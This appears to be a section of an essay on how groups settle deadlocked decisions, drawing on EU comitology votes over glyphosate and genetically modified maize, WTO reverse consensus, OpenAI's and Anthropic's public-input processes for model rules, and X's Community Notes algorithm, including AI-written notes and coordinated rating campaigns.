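A maximal lottery doesn't guarantee any particular user a good answer. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) points out that it guarantees only an average win rate of one half against any alternative. But a group often doesn't need a single result. Members can each set the temperature of their own flat, and chatbot users can each choose the length of their answers. The steward then needs a default only for people who haven't chosen, and it can use different defaults for different subgroups. It might send notices by post to members who never open the app and by message to everyone else. OpenAI has considered offering several defaults in its models.

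Separate defaults work when one person's setting doesn't affect others. The building has one roof and one stairwell, so the members have to decide about those together. If they share a heating bill, everyone pays more when one flat is heated to 26 degrees, so separate heating settings require separate meters. A chatbot that gives one user instructions for a weapon endangers people who never chose that setting.

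A group can also divide a shared thing by time or money. If the equipment is easy to move, the spare room could be a gym for 55 days out of every 100 and a workshop for 45. Each side then gets for certain what random ballot would give it on average. Heitzig and colleagues note that their methods can share out a resource instead of a probability, which removes the element of chance. This works only for resources that are useful in parts, which rules out a lift, for example.

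*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) applies the idea to an AI developer with two versions of a chatbot. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2 percent of risky prompts and refuses 12 percent of harmless requests. The lenient version gives harmful replies to 1 percent of risky prompts and refuses 2 percent of harmless requests. The developer can send each conversation to one of the two at random.

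| Share of conversations sent to the strict version | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 62.5% | 0.5% | 8.25% |
| 70% | 0.44% | 9% |
| 87.5% | 0.3% | 10.75% |
| 100% | 0.2% | 12% |

A safety team accepts at most 0.5 percent harmful replies, and a hospital accepts at most 9 percent refusals. Neither version of the model meets both limits alone, but a mixture does if between 62.5 and 70 percent of conversations use the strict version. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3 percent, at least 87.5 percent of conversations must use the strict version, and no mixture satisfies everyone. Teh and Goldberg point out that keeping the old version doesn't avoid the choice, because the old version is one of the options.

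Separate defaults might still solve the problem. Suppose the hospital accounts for a quarter of all conversations, and its users send the same kinds of prompts as everyone else. The developer could send 70 percent of the hospital's conversations to the strict version, along with every conversation from outside the hospital. The hospital would get its 9 percent, and the overall rate of harmful replies would be 0.26 percent. This works if the regulator's cap applies to the service as a whole, but if it applies to each customer, the hospital's own rate of 0.44 percent would exceed it.

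When no arrangement satisfies everyone, Teh and Goldberg choose the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject. This treats every unmet requirement alike, however serious, and the same small group could lose every time. The developer also has to find out what people will accept. Teh and Goldberg prove that a developer who follows a fixed procedure and always consults the same teams or large customers cannot guarantee anything to anyone else in the worst case. Random sampling works much better. In simulations with 500 stakeholders, asking 120 at random produced a mixture that was rejected, on average, by fewer than ten more people than the best possible mixture.

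## Leaving undecided matters to the agent or its maker

When no compromise satisfies everyone and a lottery is too risky, a group can let whoever runs the process decide. The cooperative might adopt the rule "If a vote is undecided, the steward chooses." The European Union has a similar rule for pesticides and genetically modified crops. AI developers hold the same kind of power over their models, although no users voted to give it to them.

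### How the EU treats an undecided vote

EU laws often set a standard and leave the European Commission, the EU's executive, to apply it to particular cases. For many of these decisions, the Commission must first submit a draft to a committee of representatives from the 27 member states. A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out these rules.

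Under the "examination procedure", which covers health and the environment among other subjects, the committee needs a qualified majority to give an opinion. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, at least 55 percent of the states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Three states can't block a proposal, however large their populations. An abstention makes a positive opinion harder to reach, just as a no vote does, but it doesn't help opponents get a negative opinion, because that takes a qualified majority of votes against.

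| Result of the vote | In the first committee | In the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority for | The Commission must adopt its draft | The Commission must adopt its draft |
| Qualified majority against | It may not adopt, but can amend the draft or appeal | It may not adopt |
| Neither ("no opinion") | It may adopt, with three exceptions | It may adopt, with one exception |

This is a rule with two quotas, like Christoff and Grossi's, except that the proposer decides whatever falls between them.

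In the first committee, the Commission may not adopt a draft without an opinion in these cases:

- The draft concerns taxation, financial services, the health or safety of humans, animals or plants, or certain import restrictions called definitive multilateral safeguard measures.
- The law that the draft applies rules it out.
- A simple majority of the member states (14 of 27) opposes the draft.

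The Commission can then bring an amended draft back within two months, or take the same draft to the appeal committee within one month. The Commission also chairs the appeal committee, which is made up of representatives of the same 27 states. At this stage, only the safeguard measures still need a positive opinion. If 20 states with 60 percent of the population voted against a pesticide, the Commission could still approve it, because the opponents would fall short of 65 percent of the population. The regulation's preamble contains a softer commitment that, in sensitive fields such as food safety, the Commission will avoid going against a "predominant position" in the appeal committee "as far as possible".

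Suppose the cooperative copied this rule, with a quota of 67 members to accept a proposal and 67 to reject it. If everyone voted, the steward could adopt its own proposal with only 34 yes votes. If 30 members abstained, 67 of the other 70 would have to vote no to stop it.

### Glyphosate in 2022 and 2023

Glyphosate is the active substance in the most widely used herbicide. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, but the EU's food safety and chemicals agencies disagree. The EU approves active substances only for limited periods, and an approval expires unless it is renewed. If the Commission had no power to decide, a failure to reach a decision would therefore favour glyphosate's opponents.

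The approval was due to expire on 15 December 2022, before the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) could finish its review. The Commission proposed a one-year extension. According to AgroPages (2022), which cited people at the first committee's meeting, Luxembourg, Malta and Croatia voted against, and France, Germany and Slovenia abstained. The other 21 states represented 64.73 percent of the EU's population, just short of the 65 percent required. If abstentions had not counted, the proposal would have passed easily, because the three opponents have about 1 percent of the population.

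The appeal committee also failed to reach a qualified majority when it voted on 15 November. A spokesperson said the Commission was now legally obliged to decide before the approval expired (Niang, 2022, *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year*). The Commission adopted the extension on 2 December.

In 2023 the European Commission proposed renewing glyphosate's approval for ten years. The first committee voted on 13 October and the appeal committee on 16 November, both on the same text, and neither delivered an opinion. The Commission adopted the renewal on 28 November, and it lasts until 15 December 2033. France wanted seven years and abstained. Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years* (2023) reports that Commission spokespeople, asked by journalists whether the term could still be shortened, said this was legally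 possible, but that an amended text would also need a qualified majority and there was no time left before 15 December.

The Commission was more flexible in 2017. It cut its proposal from ten years to five to win enough support, and the member states approved the shorter term. It could have adopted a draft without an opinion from them then too, so the rule alone doesn't explain the difference. Parliament voted against the ten-year proposal in 2017, whereas in 2023 most of its political groups did not support an objection. The power to decide alone may matter less when using it would meet political opposition.

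The European Commission published its reasons in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023). It noted that two full assessments of glyphosate since 2012 had found no grounds for refusing approval, and that new evidence was unlikely to change this soon. But because research on glyphosate had intensified, it limited the approval to ten years and noted that it could review the approval at any time. It also limited how much glyphosate farmers may normally use per hectare and ruled out spraying crops to dry them before harvest.

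### The maize decisions of 2025 and 2026

The same thing happened with three types of genetically modified maize. NK603 tolerates glyphosate, T25 tolerates the herbicide glufosinate, and NK603 × T25 tolerates both. Each decision renewed permission to sell the maize for food, animal feed and other uses, but not to grow it in the EU. Neither committee delivered an opinion on any of the three.

| Maize | First committee voted | Appeal committee voted | Parliament objected | Commission adopted |
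|---|---|---|---|---|
| NK603 | 14 October 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
| T25 | 12 December 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 10 March 2026 |
| NK603 × T25 | 27 April 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026) argues that the Commission should not authorise genetically modified crops without a qualified majority, and calls the practice a "persistent democratic deficit". Parliament lists 98 earlier resolutions of this kind since 2014. These resolutions do not bind the Commission, but if Parliament considers that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, the Commission must review it and say whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it.

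In its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* on NK603 maize, the European Commission replied that the law on genetically modified food requires a decision on every application, and that the Commission makes the decision when the member states don't reach one. EFSA had found the maize as safe as its conventional counterpart. The Commission gave the same answer about T25 in a second reply with the same title. It added that Parliament's right of scrutiny covers only whether the Commission exceeded its powers, so it didn't have to justify the decision on other grounds, though it then did.

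The duty to decide is different from a duty to approve. In a notice about glyphosate, the European Commission (2023) said that EU law obliged it to adopt the regulation when neither committee reached a qualified majority. But under Regulation 182/2011, the Commission "may" adopt a draft after the appeal committee gives no opinion. According to Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation, the appeal committee gave no opinion on any of the 12 drafts it discussed in 2018, and the Commission adopted 11 of them.

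Even so, the Commission may adopt only the draft that the committee has seen. A refusal or a shorter term would need a new draft and another round of votes, possibly after the approval had expired. The Commission therefore gains from having written the draft, much as the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model gains from choosing the proposal.

In 2017 the Commission proposed leaving abstentions out of the appeal committee's vote count and publishing how each state voted, which would have made it harder for governments to avoid responsibility. Parliament and the member states never adopted the plan, and the Commission withdrew it in July 2025. The member states' role complicates Parliament's complaint, because governments can abstain, let the Commission approve an unpopular product, and then blame the Commission.

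### Rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes decisions even harder to block, but the party that wants the outcome doesn't write them. When one government accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of independent experts, usually three, hears both sides and writes a ruling. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block it. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the members adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it, a rule called reverse consensus. Adoption is practically automatic because even the winner would have to agree to the rejection.

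In the EU, an undecided vote lets the Commission adopt its own plan. A WTO panel rules only on the dispute in front of it and has no plan of its own. Reverse consensus is therefore a reasonable way to settle a quarrel between two households, but a poor way to set the maintenance budget if the steward proposes the figure.

One government can disable the WTO's appeals system by blocking appointments. Governments can appeal against a panel's ruling to the Appellate Body, whose members take office only if no government objects. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal. A losing government could then stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that couldn't hear the case. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case to the EU over its restrictions on nickel ore exports. If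 the cooperative lets three members settle undecided votes, it should draw them by lot, so that no faction can keep the seats empty.

### What OpenAI did with its survey

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that compared this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time.

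That figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently, and that training on human preferences probably influenced this interpretation. The average also doesn't show where people disagreed with the document, which was mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

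OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and turned them into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model proposed changes and tested which ones brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

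Two short summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), list the main results:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
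| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

Many participants wanted more tailored political content, and a large share supported allowing erotica, so neither issue was deadlocked. OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about the political content, because people who judge one answer at a time can't see what millions of tailored messages might do to an election. But it hadn't set a level of support that would be binding, so it had discretion over every survey result, including the clear ones.

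Where participants disagreed with each other, OpenAI left the matter to future research. The existing text of its Model Spec therefore stayed in force as the default for any question that divided the public.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) published more of what the participants had written. For each of 986 prompts, the full data set lists an average of about 15 criteria for a good answer, some of which conflict. A shorter "core" version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

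One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to cover only economics, without moral or religious commentary. Others wanted it to include the Islamic context or discuss gender equality. The core version requires the answer to mention gender equality and drops the other two requests. Anyone who saw only the core version would not know that participants had disagreed.

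A follow-up study asked 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When the criteria gave two answers different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The core scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on 76 percent of pairs, so the criteria predicted the group's average view better than an individual's. The study tested the scoring method and made no further changes to the Model Spec.

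According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and a broad set of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several influences. The Spec contains defaults, which users and developers can override, and hard rules, which they can't. A poor default does less damage than a poor hard rule because people can override it. Yet OpenAI wrote in 2025 that public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority, so the public has least influence over the rules it can't override. Many of those rules guard against catastrophic harm, which is a fair reason not to settle them by survey, but also a reason for more outside scrutiny.

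### Anthropic's public constitution and the one it uses now

Anthropic ran an earlier experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote, to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes and two distinct groups of voters.

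The organisers favoured statements that both groups supported. Polis measures this by multiplying the groups' estimated levels of agreement. Suppose one group has 70 percent of the voters and the other has 30 percent:

| Statement | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 40% | 75% | 0.36 |
| Second | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

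The second statement scores higher, although fewer people support it. The scoring rule protects the smaller group from losing every time, but the organisers chose it without a vote by the participants.

The constitution left out statements that lacked agreement, including competing claims about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty. The organisers merged similar statements among the rest, rewrote them as instructions and trained a model on them. This model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

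Even if a statement is left out, a user can still ask a question it would have covered, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, which sets individual liberty against the common good. The model will answer using its other principles and whatever it learned earlier in training, so for disputed questions the reversion point was the developer's training.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers contested political questions. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer political opinions. If a user asks, it should make the best case for most viewpoints. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic set these defaults without a public vote, and businesses that build products on Claude can change them within limits.

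Under this default, the developer's political opinions influence users less than they would if the model picked a side. Claude still has to judge which questions are contested. If it judges wrongly, it either misleads people by treating a settled fact as a matter of opinion or takes a side without saying so by treating a real dispute as settled.

The approach also works better for answers than for actions. Claude can explain both sides of an argument about rent control, but a steward can't both order a new roof and leave the old one alone. An AI that has to act still needs a default rule, however fairly it describes the disagreement.

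### When discretion is better than a fixed rule

Letting the agent decide ends the deadlock, and the agent may have information the group lacked when it wrote its rules. But the agent may also have different goals from the group. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this trade-off in work published in 1984. Whether to delegate depends on how much information the agent has and how far its goals differ from the group's.

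Suppose next winter's heating repairs should cost either 30 or 50 thousand, with equal probability, and only the steward will find out which in time. The cooperative can fix the budget at 40 thousand or let the steward choose. The steward likes to spend, so it would set the budget above the right amount.

| Arrangement | Spending if 30 is right | Spending if 50 is right | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
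| Fixed budget of 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Steward adds 5 | 35 | 55 | 5 |
| Steward adds 15 | 45 | 65 | 15 |
| Steward adds 15, with a limit of 50 | 45 | 50 | 7.5 |

The slightly biased steward does better than the fixed budget, and the strongly biased one does worse. With a limit of 50 thousand, even the strongly biased steward beats the fixed budget, because it can still use what it knows but can't overspend as much. A limit is especially useful when members don't know how biased the steward is.

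The example assumes that the right amount is a matter of fact. If members disagree about how warm the building should be, knowing repair costs won't help the steward decide whose preference should win. The EU's cases involve both fact and preference. EFSA can assess whether a maize variety is safe to eat, but its expertise doesn't settle whether Europe should import crops that tolerate a herbicide it no longer approves.

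Discretion can also make deadlock more common. A steward that may adopt its own plan after an undecided vote has little reason to improve the plan once it has 34 votes. It might even prefer a divisive plan to one that 67 members would accept, if the divisive plan suits it better.

### Conditions for giving discretion to an AI

**The scope should be narrow and fixed in advance.** The cooperative could let the steward decide undecided votes on repairs costing up to 5,000, choosing only among options that were on the ballot. A rejected proposal should stay rejected. The steward should have no power to sell the garden or close the lift. These exclusions should apply at every stage, whereas the EU's exception for health and safety applies to an undecided vote in the first committee but not in the appeal committee.

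As with the fallback, the treasurer should make the choice if possible, not the steward that drafted the options.

Before it acts, the steward should publish its reasons for choosing an option over the ones that members preferred. The European Commission explained why it chose a long renewal for glyphosate, but not why ten years was better than the seven that France wanted. An AI's written reasons may be rationalisations, so members can test them by giving it the same case several times with the options in a different order. If the choice changes, the stated reasons didn't determine the choice. The steward should also record whenever it uses discretion, since Du found that language models often choose a rule for two people without being asked.

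**Decisions made by discretion should expire.** Under Regulation 182/2011, urgent measures that the Commission adopts before consulting the committee normally last no more than six months. But an expiry date is a weak check if the same decision-maker can renew the decision after another undecided vote. Glyphosate's first EU approval was due to end in June 2012, but successive extensions and renewals have kept it approved until December 2033. The scientific assessments may justify that, but the expiry dates never forced the Commission to win over more member states. In the cooperative, the steward's decisions could lapse after 60 days unless a majority of voters confirms them.

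An appeal is useful only if someone else decides it in time to affect the outcome. The EU's appeal committee amounts to a second vote by the same governments, and in the glyphosate and maize cases it produced the same result as the first. Courts are more independent but slow. In January 2023 Aurelia Stiftung, a German environmental association, asked the Commission to review the one-year glyphosate extension, and the Commission refused. The EU's General Court annulled that refusal and two similar ones in November 2025, according to Tridge's *The EU General Court sides with environmentalists against automatic extension* (2025).

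In *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court ruled that temporary extensions of a substance's approval may not be automatic or systematic, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Plant protection products* (2025). The judges explained that approvals are temporary so that substances that turn out to be dangerous don't stay on the market. Before extending an approval, the Commission must check whether the company applying for renewal helped cause the delay. The ruling may restrain future extensions, but the extension in this case had ended 23 months earlier.

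The cooperative can act faster by letting any five members suspend a decision by the steward for up to a week while everyone votes on it, with a simple majority deciding. Five members could then delay a decision but not block it on their own. In an emergency such as a burst pipe, the steward would have to act first and answer to the members afterwards. A later vote can't recover the plumber's fee, so emergencies need their own spending limit.

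AI developers could meet the same conditions without agreeing to adopt whatever a survey favors. Before asking the public, a developer could announce the level of support at which it will either adopt a change or publish its reasons for refusing. It could then report the support for every rejected proposal, show participants the final wording and set a date for reconsidering each refusal. An outside panel could hear appeals about the hard rules, so that the developer would no longer be the only judge of its own reasons, even if the panel could only require a public answer.

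## Community Notes on X: a rule that shows nothing without agreement

The European Commission and OpenAI kept the power to act when the people they consulted disagreed. The social network X gave up most of that power over Community Notes, its system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Otherwise the post stays up without a note. According to X's help page, its staff can't edit the notes, although X still designs the algorithm that selects them. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system, which Meta uses in the United States instead of outside fact-checkers.

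X publishes the notes, the ratings and the algorithm, so researchers can measure what happens when a group must meet a very high threshold to act and otherwise does nothing.

### How the algorithm looks for agreement

Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's guide explains that the majority doesn't decide. Instead, an algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) introduced fits this formula to all the ratings at once:

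predicted rating = baseline + note's helpfulness + rater's leniency + (note's position × rater's position)

The baseline reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and leniency reflects how generous a particular rater is. The positions place notes and raters on a single scale of viewpoint, with opposite signs for opposite sides. The algorithm estimates these positions from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive, so the formula predicts a better rating. The note's helpfulness is the part of its ratings that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. Most notes need a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to be shown.

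Suppose 100 people rate each of three notes. Eighty have position 1 and 20 have position −1. The baseline is 0.2, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict.

| Note | Average rating from the 80 | Average rating from the 20 | Overall average | Note's position | Helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a tax claim | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Undecided |
| On a fake photo | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | Shown |
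| On a joke | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Rejected |

The tax note is the most popular and would easily pass a two-thirds vote, but the formula attributes much of its support to the raters' viewpoints. Another thousand enthusiastic raters at position 1 wouldn't help. The note would appear only if the average rating from the other side rose from 0.1 to 0.2. Each side therefore has something close to a veto, even if few of its members take part.

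The real calculation is stricter because it also penalises large terms. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on positions. The algorithm therefore gives a note little credit for ratings that viewpoint can explain.

X has a separate test for rejecting notes. According to documentation from X (2025), a note counts as "Not Helpful" if at least three raters on each side have rated it, neither side's average is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. Notes can also fail in other ways. Like Christoff and Grossi's rule with two quotas, this system leaves some notes undecided, but people reading the post see neither the rejected notes nor the undecided ones.

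### Most notes stay undecided

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed about 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from the system's start to March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading and had at least five ratings, 11.97 percent appeared on X, raters rejected 2.81 percent, and 85.22 percent remained undecided.

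Notes about elections did worse than others in all four countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

X displayed 39 percent of the notes proposed about scams, fraud and impersonation. Few people want to defend a scam, so raters on both sides can agree about it. Politically divisive accounts rarely received a visible note. X displayed a note on 3 percent of the Elon Musk posts for which someone had proposed one, and on less than 0.1 percent of such posts from Kamala Harris's campaign.

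The algorithm was doing what its designers intended. In all 13 countries where Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check, the positions it estimated matched the main political divide on X. But the researchers didn't check whether each note was accurate. Election notes may fail more often because opponents block good ones, because partisans write more bad ones, or both. Notes on divisive subjects seldom win agreement, but the low figures don't measure how many of the notes that weren't shown deserved to appear.

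### Notes written by AI

One way to get more agreement is to write better notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued that both people and language models should write notes, but people should decide which ones to show. X began letting AI accounts write notes in 2025 and kept human raters.

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones.

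The comparison isn't quite fair to the human writers. AI accounts can only submit notes that call a post misleading, whereas about 18 percent of human notes say that a post is not misleading, and X doesn't intend those notes for display. Without them, the human success rate would be at most about 11 percent. AI accounts may also have chosen posts on which agreement was easier.

Still, the AI notes did better than human notes on every main topic, including politics, where 15.8 percent of AI notes appeared, compared with 5.7 percent of human notes. Raters who disliked a note were less likely to call it biased or argumentative if an AI had written it, so neutral wording may have won over some opponents. The AI writers were worse than human writers at judging when a post needed a note. In about half of the "Not Helpful" ratings on AI notes, raters said that the post didn't need one, and some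 of the notes fact-checked jokes.

The AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of all notes but 13.9 percent of those shown, and X hasn't said who operates them. A few operators could therefore influence which corrections people see, although they can't get a note shown without human support.

R Street Institute also proposes AI raters that represent different political perspectives and whose ratings count for less than people's. Using them would weaken the safeguard that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. If an AI rater supplied the missing support from one side, X would be estimating that side's agreement instead of obtaining it.

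### Too few raters or too much disagreement

Most notes were in the category "Needs More Ratings", which held 71.5 percent of AI notes and 79.5 percent of human ones. The category includes both notes that hardly anyone has rated and deadlocked notes, which a polarisation filter has blocked because their ratings split sharply along political lines. A blocked note may have dozens of ratings, most of them positive.

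R Street's figures suggest that a shortage of raters is not the main reason for the low display rates, though R Street says it is. It classified 7,040 of the undecided AI notes as short of ratings. The filter held back the other notes, about 15,500, which is more than two thirds of the undecided AI notes.

The study estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would appear if enough people rated them. It bases this on each account's past success rate, counting only notes that raters had accepted or rejected. Raters had accepted 88.8 percent of the AI notes in that count. This leaves out the blocked notes. With those included, only about 26 percent of the AI notes with enough ratings appeared. At that rate, rating the other 7,040 would add about 1,800 notes.

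R Street is also inconsistent about whether more ratings can unblock a note. Its introduction says that raters with other perspectives might still provide the missing support, but a later section says that additional ratings could not rescue the note. X's documentation from March 2025 supports the introduction. It says that the fitted formula always determines a note's final status, and Chuai and colleagues describe how X updates that status as ratings arrive. Probably, then, further ratings can lift a block, but only if they make the note's support less one-sided. X may have changed the filter since March 2025.

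Sending more raters to neglected notes would help with scams and fake photos that nobody has checked yet, but it would help much less with a note that both sides have already seen and disagree about.

### A false vote count in Los Angeles

Los Angeles held a primary election for mayor on 2 June 2026. At one point, the Associated Press's automated feed added votes for some candidates 60 seconds before it added votes for others, including Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. Someone took a screenshot in between, and posts soon claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes had included none for Pratt. Over the two updates, he received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

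In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly said the claim was false, and many cited the county's results or another public record of the count. Eight argued that it was true, and none of the 60 notes appeared on the posts.

The problem was a lack of agreement, not of evidence or ratings. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, had reviewed the records and also called the claim false. A tracking tool classified nearly all the notes as having reached no consensus. AI accounts had written 13 of the notes, so the neutral style that helped AI writers elsewhere wasn't enough here.

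DiResta concludes that a faction committed to a false claim can in effect veto its correction. The case fits that explanation well, but it doesn't show why individual raters voted as they did. Some may have distrusted the sources, and others may have wanted the rumour to spread. Most people who rate a note came across the post themselves, and they may not represent both sides well. DiResta chose the case because the system had failed, so the case can't show how often this happens.

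### Notes that disappear after display

A note may win enough agreement to be displayed and later lose it. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes from the system's public launch in late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them and later removed 13,202, or 30.2 percent of those displayed, because their ratings no longer met the standard. X was more likely to remove notes about politics or health and notes on posts by accounts with many followers.

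Displaying a note attracted more raters. Ratings per 15 minutes immediately rose by 17 percent for notes that stayed up and by 90 percent for notes that later disappeared. After display, people whose past ratings resembled the note writer's rated the note more favourably, while people with opposing records rated it less favourably. These opponents provided only 7.9 percent of the ratings in the four hours before and after display.

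When Chuai and colleagues recalculated the scores without the opponents' ratings, helpfulness rose most for the notes that had disappeared. This is good evidence that a small group had a large effect, but it doesn't show that the group did anything wrong. A system that requires agreement between opposing sides is supposed to count their objections. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate sincere disagreement from coordinated manipulation.

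There is more direct evidence that some people try to coordinate their ratings. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a baseless claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note became visible about three hours after the post. A Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note "not helpful". About a day later, the note was no longer visible. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another one had urged subscribers to rate notes. The Kennedy note might have disappeared even without the campaign.

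Coordinated raters can also get bad notes displayed. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) calculated from X's past data that fewer than ten strategic ratings per note could have pushed up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold. Even a "Not Helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose 20 more people give the tax note from the earlier example a "Not Helpful" rating of 0, and their past ratings place them at position 2, further out on the side that supports the note. Their disapproval makes the note's support look less partisan. If the raters' positions stay fixed and there are no penalties, the note's helpfulness rises from 0.35 to 0.40, which is enough for it to be displayed.

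X has since added defences against such strategies. It also holds back every new note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. As a result, fewer notes appear briefly and then vanish, but posts have more time to spread uncorrected.

Another proposal, from Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, would take the quality of raters into account. They point out that X's formula gives all raters equal influence after adjusting for ideology. Their version would need fewer ratings and be harder to manipulate. It might stop careless raters from blocking a good note, but a note would still need support from both sides.

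### The case for showing nothing

The strict rule has kept some false notes off the site. In the Los Angeles case, it blocked the eight notes that defended the rumour as well as the 51 that corrected it. It also blocked a note from X's AI drafting tool that seemed to confirm the rumour, because the tool had checked whether the screenshot was real but not whether the claim was true. The tool later corrected that note. Under simple majority rule, whichever side had more raters on a post could have attached its own version of events.

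There is also evidence that the notes X does display are useful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti summarise research from the pilot, in which people who saw a selected note were less likely to share the post or agree with its misleading claim. Later studies also found that people shared posts less after a note appeared. Independent researchers have found that the selected notes largely match professional fact-checkers' judgments, and that users trust them more than warnings from experts.

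A lower threshold could reduce that trust, since each side would see more notes that it considered partisan, but nobody has measured by how much. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, one of the designers, gives a different reason for the trust: notes contain specific details about the post instead of just a warning flag. If Coleman is right, X could relax the threshold somewhat without losing all of that trust. X could test this by showing a random sample of users some notes that narrowly missed the threshold and asking users on both sides how much they trust the system.

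### Whom the fallback favours

When raters deadlock, the post stays uncorrected, so its author gets what they want without winning any votes. The rule most favours people who post misleading claims that one side wants to believe. Scammers benefit much less, because they have no political faction to protect them.

Delay also helps post authors. Between January and March 2025, half of the notes that eventually appeared did so more than 15 hours after the post. By then, many people have already read a popular post.

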